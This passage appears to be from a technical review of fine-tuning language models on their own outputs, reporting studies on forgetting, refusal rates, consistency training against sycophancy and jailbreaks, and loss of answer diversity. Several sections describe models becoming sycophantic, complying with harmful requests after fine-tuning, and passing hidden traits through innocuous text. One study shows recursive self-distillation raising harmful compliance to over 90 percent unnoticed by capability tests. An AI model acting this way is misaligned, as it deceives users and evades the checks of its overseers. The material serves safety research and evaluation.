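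Yang and colleagues measured safety crudely. They used one set of prompts and fixed suffixes, whereas a real attacker would try other approaches, and they identified safe responses by matching keywords. Keyword matching can count a harmless but confused reply as unsafe and miss harmful content that follows an apology. It may also bias the results in favour of rewording, because a model that keeps its usual phrasing is more likely to refuse in the expected words. Most of the results come from Llama 2, an old model.

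In a similar test, Wu and colleagues found that training on reference answers barely changed how often models refused harmful requests. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B on the MBPP reference answers and had GPT-4.1 judge the models' responses to AdvBench. Gemma refused 98.5 percent of the requests before training and 98.8 percent afterward, and Llama's refusal rate also changed little. But both models had lost less than 2 percent of their ability on other tasks, so the test doesn't show whether heavier forgetting would weaken refusals. Wu and colleagues also tested only reference answers and masking, not the models' own answers.

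### Tests on newer models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) report the most direct later test in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the answers supplied with the data sets. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

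Training on the supplied answers made the model much more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training on its own answers had a far smaller effect. With the Dolly questions, it made the model slightly safer after one epoch, though by the end of training the model was a little less safe than when it started. The Alpaca answers came from an OpenAI model, so unfamiliar text can weaken refusals whether a person or another model wrote it.

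Fraser and colleagues did not check the model's answers against the references. As derived earlier, a model learns nothing on average from its own unfiltered samples, so it is unsurprising that training on them changed its refusals little. The experiment rules out the mechanics of fine-tuning as the main cause of the damage, but it doesn't show how much safety a model would keep while learning a new task from its own correct answers.

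The repeated runs also show that a single safety measurement can be unreliable. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama complied with between 73 and 82 percent of the unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. This variation could explain Yang and colleagues' five-point advantage on GSM8K without a suffix, but it almost certainly doesn't explain their 46-point advantage on Dolly with a suffix.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers left their safety almost unchanged. This fits the earlier result that models forget less when they train on freshly sampled answers.

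*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no safety examples, the models complied with an average of 20 to 37 percent of harmful requests. Versions that had first trained on safety material they wrote themselves complied with 5 to 11 percent. Because that material also added a stage of safety training, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the model's own words.

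### Mixing in safety examples

Another remedy is to add examples of safe behavior to the training set. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus varying numbers of safety examples. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the model's responses averaged 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random and 0.57 with 1,000.

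The choice of examples also mattered. With 150 refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm, the score fell to 1.19. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time with these examples and 27 percent with the random ones. Adding too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated two ways of using such examples. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in succession: programming, summarizing German news and answering science questions. For each task, they mixed 500 safety examples into 5,000 task examples. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a suspicious-looking but harmless request with a helpful answer.

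One version trained the model to reproduce the supplied responses. Another trained it to match the starting model's logits at each position in those responses. Matching the logits resembles training on a model's own answers because it preserves the starting model's behavior.

On average, training Mistral on the supplied responses lowered its compliance with harmful requests by 51.1 percentage points compared with the starting model, but raised its refusals of harmless requests by 53.4 points. Matching the logits lowered harmful compliance by 5.4 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by 5.1. Llama showed the same pattern, and scores on the three tasks were similar with either method.

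Matching the logits therefore prevented most of the erosion but did not fix the model's existing tendency to comply with harmful requests. For compliance to fall by 51 points, Mistral must have complied with at least 51 percent of the harmful requests before training. After logit matching, it still complied with at least 45 percent. A developer can try to preserve the starting model's refusals if they are satisfactory, but otherwise needs examples of better behavior.

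A developer could combine the two remedies by adding safety examples to a set of reworded task answers, but none of these experiments tested that. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also collected the starting model's own responses to the safety prompts, but they used them only to select prompts, so it is unclear whether training on the model's own refusals would cause fewer unnecessary refusals.

### Teaching safety with the model's own answers

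Developers can also use a model's own text to make it safer. Safety training often uses refusals and reasoning written by a stronger model, but these can themselves cause distribution shift. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found this with LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images. Training on outside safety data made attacks less successful, but it also led the model to refuse harmless requests more often. The trained model's outputs were also much less probable under the starting model.

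*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety data. A model asked directly for a harmful answer may produce few usable refusals, so the method adds an instruction encouraging it to reason about safety. A separate classifier keeps only the safe responses. The model also answers harmless prompts, and the developer fine-tunes it on both sets. Much like the reference answer in rewording, the instruction helps the model produce a good response that it would rarely give unaided.

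Safety training on a model's own stored answers can still reduce its reasoning ability. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared training on another model's answers, on the model's own stored answers, and on answers sampled during training. With the same amount of data, answers sampled during training gave the best balance of safety and reasoning. The largest advantage was 8.85 points, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

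### Consistency training

A model may handle a plain request well but fail when someone adds misleading or manipulative text. For example, it may agree with a user who says they believe a wrong answer, which is called sycophancy. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's refusals, for instance by presenting a harmful request as part of a story.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use the model's good answers to correct its bad ones. The starting model first answers a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2?" The developer then trains it to give the same answer to a manipulated version, in which the user says they prefer 5. In symbols, the method samples

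$$y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

and minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{manipulated}}).$$

Consistency training deliberately uses the mismatch between the two prompts to teach the model to respond as if the added text were absent, whereas in rewording the mismatch is a side effect that developers try to limit.

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that a model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. This gave 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. After one epoch of training, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash on one test fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent.

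The model also became less helpful. After training, it answered about 76 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, well below its original rate. This figure comes from two tests with only 191 prompts in total, and Irpan and colleagues had not added training examples to discourage unnecessary refusals. Some gentler training settings preserved more helpfulness but improved safety less.

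### Fresh targets and older ones

Irpan and colleagues also tested whether the answers needed to come from the current model. Developers often reuse safety data from older models, but those answers may follow rules the developer has since changed, and they may reflect the older models' weaker abilities.

For sycophancy, the older answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four of the five models tested resisted sycophancy less well after training on these answers than after training on fresh ones, and the fifth, a small model, did equally well with both. Training on fresh answers did not reduce general-knowledge scores and slightly improved them for two of the larger models.

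The jailbreak results were mixed. The older answers in these experiments came from the previous generation of the same model family, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on them sometimes worked better than training on fresh answers, and it left Gemini 2.5 Flash more willing to answer one set of harmless requests. However, it consistently led to lower general-knowledge scores.

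Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may have been too recent for its answers to do much harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo was much weaker and came from another company, so the sycophancy experiment can't separate the effect of poor answers from the effect of unfamiliar ones. The results support using fresh answers over answers from a much weaker model, but they don't show that every answer must be the model's own.

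Training on a model's own answers can still harm it if a developer generates them once and stores them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary consistency training, which uses stored answers, with a version that samples new answers throughout training. Averaged over three models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4 percent to 11.2 percent with stored answers and to 8.1 percent with new ones.

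The two versions did about equally well against a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained an attacking model against each defended model. The attacks succeeded on about 12 and 4 percent of new harmful requests against two Qwen models trained on stored answers, compared with 0 and 1 percent for the versions trained on fresh samples. (The paper's overall figures for stored answers conflict, with an average success rate of about 5 percent in the results and 13 percent in the abstract.)

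The choice between stored answers and fresh samples had a larger effect on the model's other abilities. After training on stored answers to resist jailbreaks, the open model gpt-oss-20b scored below 10 percent on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. It kept much more of its ability when trained on fresh samples. Training against sycophancy lowered its scores on the same tests by 15 to 35 points with stored answers and by at most about 7 points with fresh samples.

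This seems to conflict with Irpan and colleagues' finding that stored answers did not harm general knowledge. However, they tried several learning rates and chose among the results partly by general-knowledge accuracy, which may have ruled out the damaging settings. The jailbreak data in Han and colleagues' study was also very narrow, with only 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions. Training a model almost entirely on refusals can still change it a great deal, even if it wrote them itself.

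### Faults that own answers preserve

Training on a model's own answers also tends to preserve its faults. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers to mathematics problems begin by flattering the user, and this is equally common in right and wrong answers. If a check compares only final numbers, about 30 percent of the answers it accepts will be flattering too. Choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity could raise that share if the flattering opening is highly predictable.

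The same applies to any fault that the equivalence check doesn't test, such as overconfidence or a political bias. Reference answers written by careful people might have corrected the fault, but rewording them can undo this by restoring the model's usual tone and removing expressions of doubt. The risk is greater in consistency training because a bad answer to the clean prompt would become the target for every manipulated version of that prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they used only prompts that the model already handled safely.

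A model can pass a trait to another model through text that shows no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also developed a stronger preference for owls, but generally only when both models started from the same base model. Filtering out references to the trait did not prevent this.

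Any traits the training data could carry matter little when the starting model writes the data, because it already has them, but they could matter when an altered copy of the model does. Wang and colleagues' rewriter is an altered copy, and any unwanted trait it acquired during reinforcement learning might pass to the final model through rewordings that look correct. Wang and colleagues did not test for this.

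Repeated training on a model's own text can also create a fault that the model did not start with. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, began with 20 harmful requests that their models handled safely. They trained each model to match, on the prompt alone, the token probabilities it had produced when the prompt included a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent". The updated model then generated the targets for the next round.

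In one version of this procedure, compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 14B and from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3 14B. Adding the cue to the original models' prompts did not increase their compliance and in some cases lowered it. The fine-tuned models kept their mathematics and instruction-following abilities, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the change.

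Rewording also relies on extra context, but a developer usually does it once, on ordinary task questions, and the context is a useful reference answer rather than an unrelated cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not find this effect with randomly chosen harmless prompts, though they could produce it with harmless prompts selected for that purpose. The risk therefore seems low for a single round of rewording, but a developer who generates new targets after every epoch should test refusals after each round.

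## When the method fails

Training a model on its own text works best when the model can already express what it needs to learn, so the method is less suited to adding new facts or a new writing style. It can also do harm when the model can see a full solution while writing, or when a developer repeats the method for many rounds.

### Facts the model has never seen

Rewording a reference answer doesn't make an unfamiliar fact in it probable. Suppose the answer to a question about Dara Venn, an invented person, is that she works for a company called Orsel. The model can put this in a sentence with familiar wording, but nothing in the question makes the name "Orsel" likely.

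The experiments in *MIXSD* (2026) test this with an invented world of people, places and organisations. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models for 20 epochs on direct questions, such as who employs a given person. Besides reference answers and rewordings, they tried targets that switch at random between two prompts. One prompt contains the question and the reference answer, and the other contains only the question. With a mixing rate of $\lambda$, each new token comes from

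$$y_t \sim \begin{cases} p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{\text{ref}}, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda, \\ p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \lambda. \end{cases}$$

Both prompts continue from the same text generated so far. A mixing rate of zero gives an ordinary rewording, and higher rates bring the text closer to what the model would write without the fact. The question-only prompt can lead to a wrong name, so the researchers check each result with a rule. If a result fails, the model tries up to ten more times, and the researchers drop the question if all of those tries fail.

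Each cell below gives the percentage of trained facts that the model recalled, then its average score on AIME 2024, MATH-500, GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU:

| Training text | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| Reference answers | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| Reworded answers (rate 0) | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| Mixed, rate 0.3 | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
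| Mixed, rate 0.5 | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| Mixed, rate 0.7 | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

Ordinary rewording protected the two larger models but left the smallest with an even lower general average than training on the reference answers did. On two other sets of facts, rewording did slightly better than the reference answers for the smallest model, but the model still lost more than three quarters of its general score.

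Model size alone doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers taught the 1.7B model invented arithmetic operations, it kept a general average of 38.0 after training on rewordings, but only 3.2 after training on reference answers. The reference answers consist of steps such as adding or reversing digits, which even a small model can reword.

Mixing helped the smallest model most, but it did not remove the improbable tokens. In the 1.7B model's targets, tokens with a probability below about 0.03 percent made up 33 percent of the reference answers, 13 percent of the rewordings and 8 percent of the answers mixed at a rate of 0.3. The number of these tokens hardly changed (818, 758 and 853). Rewording and mixing surrounded the new names with predictable words, which may have helped the model keep its usual behavior while it learned the names.

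The surrounding text may also help explain why the models differed. According to the published counts, the 4B model's rewordings were about ten times as long as the reference answers, while the 1.7B model's were only about twice as long. But the 8B model's rewordings were only three times as long, and they also protected it well.

Mixing weakens learning. At a rate of 0.7, the smallest and largest models had little more than 70 percent recall. On the arithmetic operations, the 8B model scored 89 percent at a rate of 0.3 and 52 percent at 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 real factual questions, one epoch of training on reference answers raised the 4B model's score from 3.4 to 18.8 percent, while mixing at 0.3 raised it only to 10.5 percent. Dropped questions may account for some of that shortfall. The general average was still higher with mixing, at 76.2 compared with 26.6 for reference answers.

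A developer who doesn't need the facts in the model's parameters can put them in the prompt instead. Before training, the three models correctly answered 100, 84 and 98 percent of the questions about the invented world when the prompt contained the relevant fact and 50 others. After training on the reference answers, the smallest model scored 9 percent on this test. It also began answering unrelated questions with invented names, such as "Ormavel Valley" for an arithmetic problem.

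### Measuring the direction of an update

*MIXSD* also measures whether training changes the parameters that matter most to a model's existing abilities. The Fisher information of a parameter, $F_i$, is the average squared gradient of the log probability with respect to that parameter. It is large where a small change would alter the model's predictions a lot. If training changes parameter $i$ by $\Delta_i$ and the model has $d$ parameters, the alignment ratio is

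$$R = \frac{\sum_i F_i \Delta_i^2 \,\big/\, \sum_i \Delta_i^2}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i F_i}.$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, with Fisher information of 9 and 1. Changing only the first gives a ratio of 1.8, changing only the second gives 0.2, and changing both equally gives 1. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the change.

Across about 40 checkpoints for each model size, forgetting had a correlation of 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 with this ratio, but only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 with the squared size of the update. For example, the 8B model's update was larger when it learned the invented facts from mixed answers than from reference answers (88.6 against 61.9), but it lost 2.2 points of general ability instead of 26.0.

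This supports the earlier evidence that direction matters more than size, with two reservations. The researchers estimated the Fisher information from examples in the same five benchmarks they used to measure forgetting, so the ratio may predict losses on other tests less well. In some comparisons, the ratio also wrongly predicts which answers cause more forgetting. On the arithmetic operations, the 8B model had a higher ratio with mixed answers than with reference answers (1.39 against 1.25), yet it lost less than a third as much general ability with the mixed answers.

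### Rewording that makes no difference

Rewording can also have almost no effect on average, as in the *RAFT* comparison described earlier. Across the 15 combinations of model and subject in that comparison, rewording gave higher accuracy on the trained material in seven, lower in three and the same in five. On MS-Bench, it did better in seven combinations and worse in seven.

The worst case was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini when trained on law and government. Its MS-Bench score fell from 52.5 percent to 17.0 percent after training on reference answers, and to 14.5 percent after training on its own rewordings of them.

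These results come from models that learned little. No method raised accuracy on any subject above 30 percent, and many of the gaps between methods amount to one or two test questions. The comparison is good evidence that rewording doesn't always help, but it is too weak to rank methods that score within a few points of each other.

*RAFT*'s own method trains the model on fused answers, which merge each accepted rewording with the reference. During training, the current model also writes its own answer to each question. An added loss term penalises the difference between its token probabilities on that answer and those of the starting model, which has the fused answer in its prompt.

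The following averages, in percent, cover SmolLM3-3B on three subjects (law, science and culture):

| Training | Trained subject | MS-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 68.0 | 31.2 |
| Reference answers | 11.4 | 61.2 | 24.6 |
| Reworded answers | 11.1 | 58.7 | 25.9 |
| Fused answers | 12.8 | 64.0 | 26.9 |
| Fused answers and added term | 17.0 | 66.7 | 31.1 |

Training on the fused answers led to about one more correct test question per subject than training on the reference answers, and to scores two to three points higher on the general tests. The added term helped more and almost eliminated the drop in the IFEval score. The experiment didn't include the added term with plain reference answers, so it doesn't show whether fusing was necessary.

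The full method also worked better on some subjects than others. When Phi-4-mini was trained on law, the method almost eliminated the drop in its MS-Bench score, which was 51.5 percent. But after training on general web material, the model scored 31.5 percent with the full method, compared with 40.0 percent with reference answers.

A developer who sees no benefit from rewording should first compare the model's perplexity on the rewordings and on the reference answers, given only the question. If they are close, the model has probably copied the reference or had to keep too many unfamiliar details. If rewording lowered perplexity but forgetting continues, a lower learning rate or an added penalty is more likely to help than another rewording prompt.

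### Solutions without second thoughts

Some models write long reasoning before they answer, trying ideas, expressing doubt and starting again. A model with the solution in its prompt has less need to do this. Its rewording may therefore be correct but leave out these steps, which the model needs when it isn't given the solution.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, varied how much of a solution the model could see. They describe the information that a prompt addition $c$ gives about an ideal answer $y^*$ as the fall in entropy,

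$$I(y^*; c \mid x) = H(y^* \mid x) - H(y^* \mid x, c).$$

This measure of information is zero if the model sees only the problem. The researchers did not calculate it for the other conditions, but reasoned that a complete solution must carry at least as much information as an extract from it or a rewording of it.

They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, solved in one to four of eight attempts. To measure doubt, they counted ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column divides their count by the average length:

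| Added to the problem | Correct | Average tokens | Doubt words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its long reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Rewording of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution in view, the model wrote one seventh as much and expressed doubt a third as often per token.

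The next experiment tested stored answers. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written either from the problem alone or with the full solution in view. The table gives scores in percent on four mathematics tests:

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written from the problem alone | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
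| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training the model on its own unaided answers changed its scores little, but training it on answers written with the solution as a guide cut its AIME scores by almost two thirds. Both sets contained only correct answers, so all of them would have passed an equivalence check.

The guided answers were also much shorter than the unaided ones, averaging about 2,000 tokens rather than 12,000, so the second model also learned to stop much sooner. To isolate the effect of doubt, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell, though by less than in the self-distillation experiments described next. This is evidence that suppressing doubt does harm, but the penalty also shortened the answers, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of the extra work that usually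 follows it.

Most of the paper is about a different kind of training, in which the model answers without help and a copy of it that can see the solution supplies target probabilities for each token. When the copy saw the full solution, this training lowered the AIME 2024 score by about 40 percent for the DeepSeek model, 12 percent for Qwen3 8B and 46 percent for Qwen3 1.7B. A lower learning rate only delayed the decline. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) cites several studies in which such training made models worse at long reasoning. According to *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026), Harne and colleagues found that a teacher with extra information penalises exploratory tokens.

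Performance drops most on unfamiliar problems because the model can't rely on a method it has practised. The same kind of training made answers shorter and more accurate on one chemistry data set, but the 2,400 questions in that set cover only six types, and the test uses the same six. Kim and colleagues then varied the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512. With 128 or fewer, the model quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. The smaller training sets hurt performance on new competition problems the most.

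In one example, the models had to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that its rows and columns add up to given totals. The digits in each column must add up to 9 and those in the top row to 8, which leaves 45 possible grids. The model trained with solutions in view worked out both conditions but then applied only the first, and answered 1,000. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning kept checking its work and got 45.

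The experiment with 800 answers applies directly to stored rewordings, but it is an extreme case. The solution in the prompt was an earlier correct answer with thousands of tokens of reasoning, which the model condensed. Solutions in an ordinary data set are closer to the short write-up in the second row of the first table, and with that write-up the model still did most of the reasoning itself. The risk also depends on the model. Qwen3 8B with its long reasoning switched off expressed little doubt to begin with, so training had little to remove. Training with solutions in view raised its AMC 2023 score from 67 to 73 percent and lowered its AIME 2024 score only from 25 to 23 percent.

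For a reasoning model, the safest remedy is to sample more unaided answers before trying rewordings. If the model still needs help, the developer can show it the short write-up without the reasoning. In the experiment, answers produced this way kept most of their expressions of doubt, but more of them were wrong and would have failed the check. Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune on stored answers of this kind. In the other kind of training they tried, the short write-up did less harm than the full solution, but the model still ended up worse than it started.

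Asking for doubt in the prompt is a weak substitute for withholding the solution. When the researchers gave the model a solution but told it to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, it used 31.4 doubt words per answer, far fewer than the 182.5 it used without a solution.

### Shrinking variety

The training set contains only a few randomly sampled answers to each question, so it can lose some of the variety among right answers that filtering preserves in theory.

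Suppose a model has two right answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after filtering. Two samples then differ from each other with a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. If the model exactly learned the proportions among $n$ stored answers, and the developer repeated this for $r$ rounds, the expected probability of a difference would be

$$0.48\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^r.$$

With five stored answers, it falls to 0.38 after one round and 0.16 after five. With a single stored answer, it falls to zero immediately. Real models don't memorise this perfectly, so the decline should be slower, but the formula shows why it is bad to combine small samples with repeated rounds. Always keeping the answer with the lowest perplexity would speed up the decline.

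A single round of training on a model's own answers can be nearly harmless. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on five of its own unfiltered answers per programming problem. The share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts rose by 0.7 and 1.8 points on two tests and fell by 3.4 points on a third. Its correct programs became less varied in structure on one test and slightly more varied on the other two.

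Training a model on its own answers is riskier when repeated over several rounds. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, first trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on reference answers. In each later round, they sampled 50 answers per question from the latest model and trained it on the correct ones. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.6 to 53.9 percent. Across tasks, accuracy usually levelled off after four or five rounds, while the models gave less varied solutions and did worse on unfamiliar problems.

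In *Mind the Gap: Examining the Self-Improvement Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), a different paper from the one by Zhao and colleagues, researchers repeatedly trained Qwen 1.5 7B on GSM8K. When they checked answers against the correct results, the share of problems that the model could solve at least once in many attempts did not fall. It did fall when a larger model judged the answers, because training reinforced wrong answers that the judge had accepted. The first result seems to contradict the finding above, but the two papers measure different things. A model can keep solving the same problems while its solutions become more alike.

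Filtering can also remove useful variety in a model's reasoning. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered reasoning traces scored 53.3 percent on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, while one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 33.3 percent. The filter had removed many long traces on hard problems. But the filtered set was also less than half the size, and the gap is only six of 30 problems, so the result is a weak reason to train on wrong answers. It better supports keeping the hard questions in the set with reworded or reference answers.

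Sometimes the sampling software causes the failure. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that vLLM can give every prompt in a batch the same sequence of random numbers if the developer sets one seed for the batch. Reusing that seed in every round repeats the sequence, so the tokens sampled before become more probable and are sampled again. After three rounds with the small model StableLM 2 1.6B, 46 percent of its samples still began with the same phrase even when each request had its own seed. A developer can avoid this by using a different seed for each request and each round.

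No single measure of variety is enough. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) cites evidence that repeated training on a model's own output reduces variety in words and grammar more than in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found the opposite in models that had been through several kinds of training, which often expressed the same content in different words. Some of Liu and Han's models produced text that became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high. Average accuracy can also hide a loss of variety, so *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) recommends also measuring how many problems a model solves when given several attempts.

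Storing several answers per question slows the decline in variety, and a developer can choose answers that differ from each other. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) collected a larger pool of answers and considered variety when selecting from it. This raised measures of variety by 10 to 45 percent compared with ordinary repeated training, without reducing answer quality.

Fithian and colleagues had a model write five answers in sequence, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for a different solution. They then trained it to give each answer from the question alone. After training, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts rose by 11 to 13 percentage points, but its accuracy on a single attempt fell by 2 to 6 points. This trade-off makes sense if a program can test many attempts, but not if a user will see only one.

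### When the style is the lesson

Rewording can fail when the developer wants to teach the reference answer's style, because it replaces that style with the model's own. Suppose a delivery company wants its assistant to answer questions about parcels with only a status and a date. A reference answer might be "Out for delivery. Arrives Tuesday." The model rewords it as "Thanks for getting in touch! Your parcel is out for delivery and should arrive on Tuesday. Is there anything else I can help with?"

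The rewording has the same meaning and a low perplexity, so it passes the check and replaces the reference. After training on thousands of such answers, the assistant would still be chatty. Correctness scores would not reveal the problem, because every answer contains the right status and date.

Reference answers can effectively teach a model their style, even when the developer doesn't intend it. *MIXSD* trained Qwen3 1.7B on invented facts with short template answers. The model then answered 73 percent of HumanEval's programming problems with a short boxed answer and no program, and 60 percent of MMLU questions with little or no reasoning. Part of the forgetting in the first table of this section therefore comes from a learned answer format. Rewording the reference answers helps avoid such habits, so it is counterproductive when the developer wants the model to learn them.

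Small details of format can also matter. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes fine-tuning reasoning models on answers that contain no reasoning, with either an empty reasoning block before each answer or no block. On a programming test outside the training data, a Llama reasoning model with 8 billion parameters still produced valid reasoning in 93 percent of its responses after training with the empty blocks, but in only 69 percent after training without them.

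A developer can often teach a style in the model's own words by describing the style in the rewording prompt, for example "give only the status and date". The developer then leaves that instruction out of the training prompt, so the model learns to follow the style without being asked. The equivalence check should also test the style, with a length limit or a program that checks the format. If the exact wording matters, as in a legal notice, the reference answer is the better target.

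### Symptoms and measurements

Several of these failures leave accuracy on the trained task unchanged or even improve it, so a developer needs other measurements to find them:

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Names from the training data appear in unrelated answers | The model learned new facts from very improbable text | Pass rate before training; share of tokens with a probability below 0.1 percent |
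| Reworded and reference answers give the same results | Rewording changed too little, or the content is unfamiliar | Perplexity of both, given only the question; results at several learning rates |
| Answers become shorter and accuracy falls on unfamiliar problems | The model saw full solutions when it wrote the targets | Length and doubt words per 1,000 tokens, with and without the solution in view |
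| The first attempt improves, but further attempts solve few new problems | Variety has shrunk | Problems solved in 1, 10 and 100 attempts; number of different methods among the correct answers |
| Many answers begin with the same phrase | The sampler reused a seed, or the selection rule favours predictable text | Most common openings in each round; seeds for each request |
| Answers are correct but have the wrong length, tone or format | Rewording removed the intended style | Length and format of the references, the stored targets and the trained model's answers |
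| The model stops showing its reasoning | The training answers taught it a shorter format | Share of responses with valid reasoning, on both trained and untrained tasks |

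## Generating targets during training, and other ways to limit change

As training changes the model, stored targets become less like what it would now write. Sampling new targets at the start of each epoch, as Chen and colleagues did, keeps them up to date. But this method still requires checking that the sampled answers are equivalent to the reference answers, and it doesn't help with questions that the model always gets wrong. Some newer methods need no check, because they use the reference answer to correct the model's probabilities one token at a time.

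### How on-policy SDFT works

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) call their method Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). Yang and colleagues had used the same name in 2024 for rewording every reference answer before training. Both methods show the model the question together with the reference answer. In the 2024 method, rewriting SDFT, the model writes the training text from that prompt. In the 2026 method, on-policy SDFT, the model writes the text from the question alone and is trained to match the probabilities it produces when it also sees the reference answer.

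The model plays two roles. The student is the model in training, and the teacher is a slowly changing copy of it. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student samples one answer to the question, without help.
2. The teacher receives the question, the reference answer and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but at each position in the student's answer it gives a probability for every possible next token.
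3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position.
4. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's.

With $\phi$ for the teacher's parameters, the loss for one question is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\text{ref}}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

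The paper's theory uses the other direction, with the student as $P$, but the researchers found that this one worked better in practice.

In the example of the coat that costs $80 after a 20 percent discount, suppose that after writing "80" the student gives "×" a probability of 0.7 (it is about to add 20 percent) and "/" a probability of 0.3. The teacher is given "80 / 0.8 = 100" and assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at this position is 0.79 nats, and the loss pushes the logit of "/" up by 0.6 and that of "×" down by 0.6. The student learns to favor "/" here even if it wrote "×" and got the problem wrong. Where the reference answer doesn't affect the next token, the student's and teacher's probabilities nearly agree, so the loss changes almost nothing.

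The teacher has to lag behind the student. After each step its parameters become

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\phi,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.01, the teacher takes about 69 steps to cover half the distance to a student that has stopped changing. A frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results, because it didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable.

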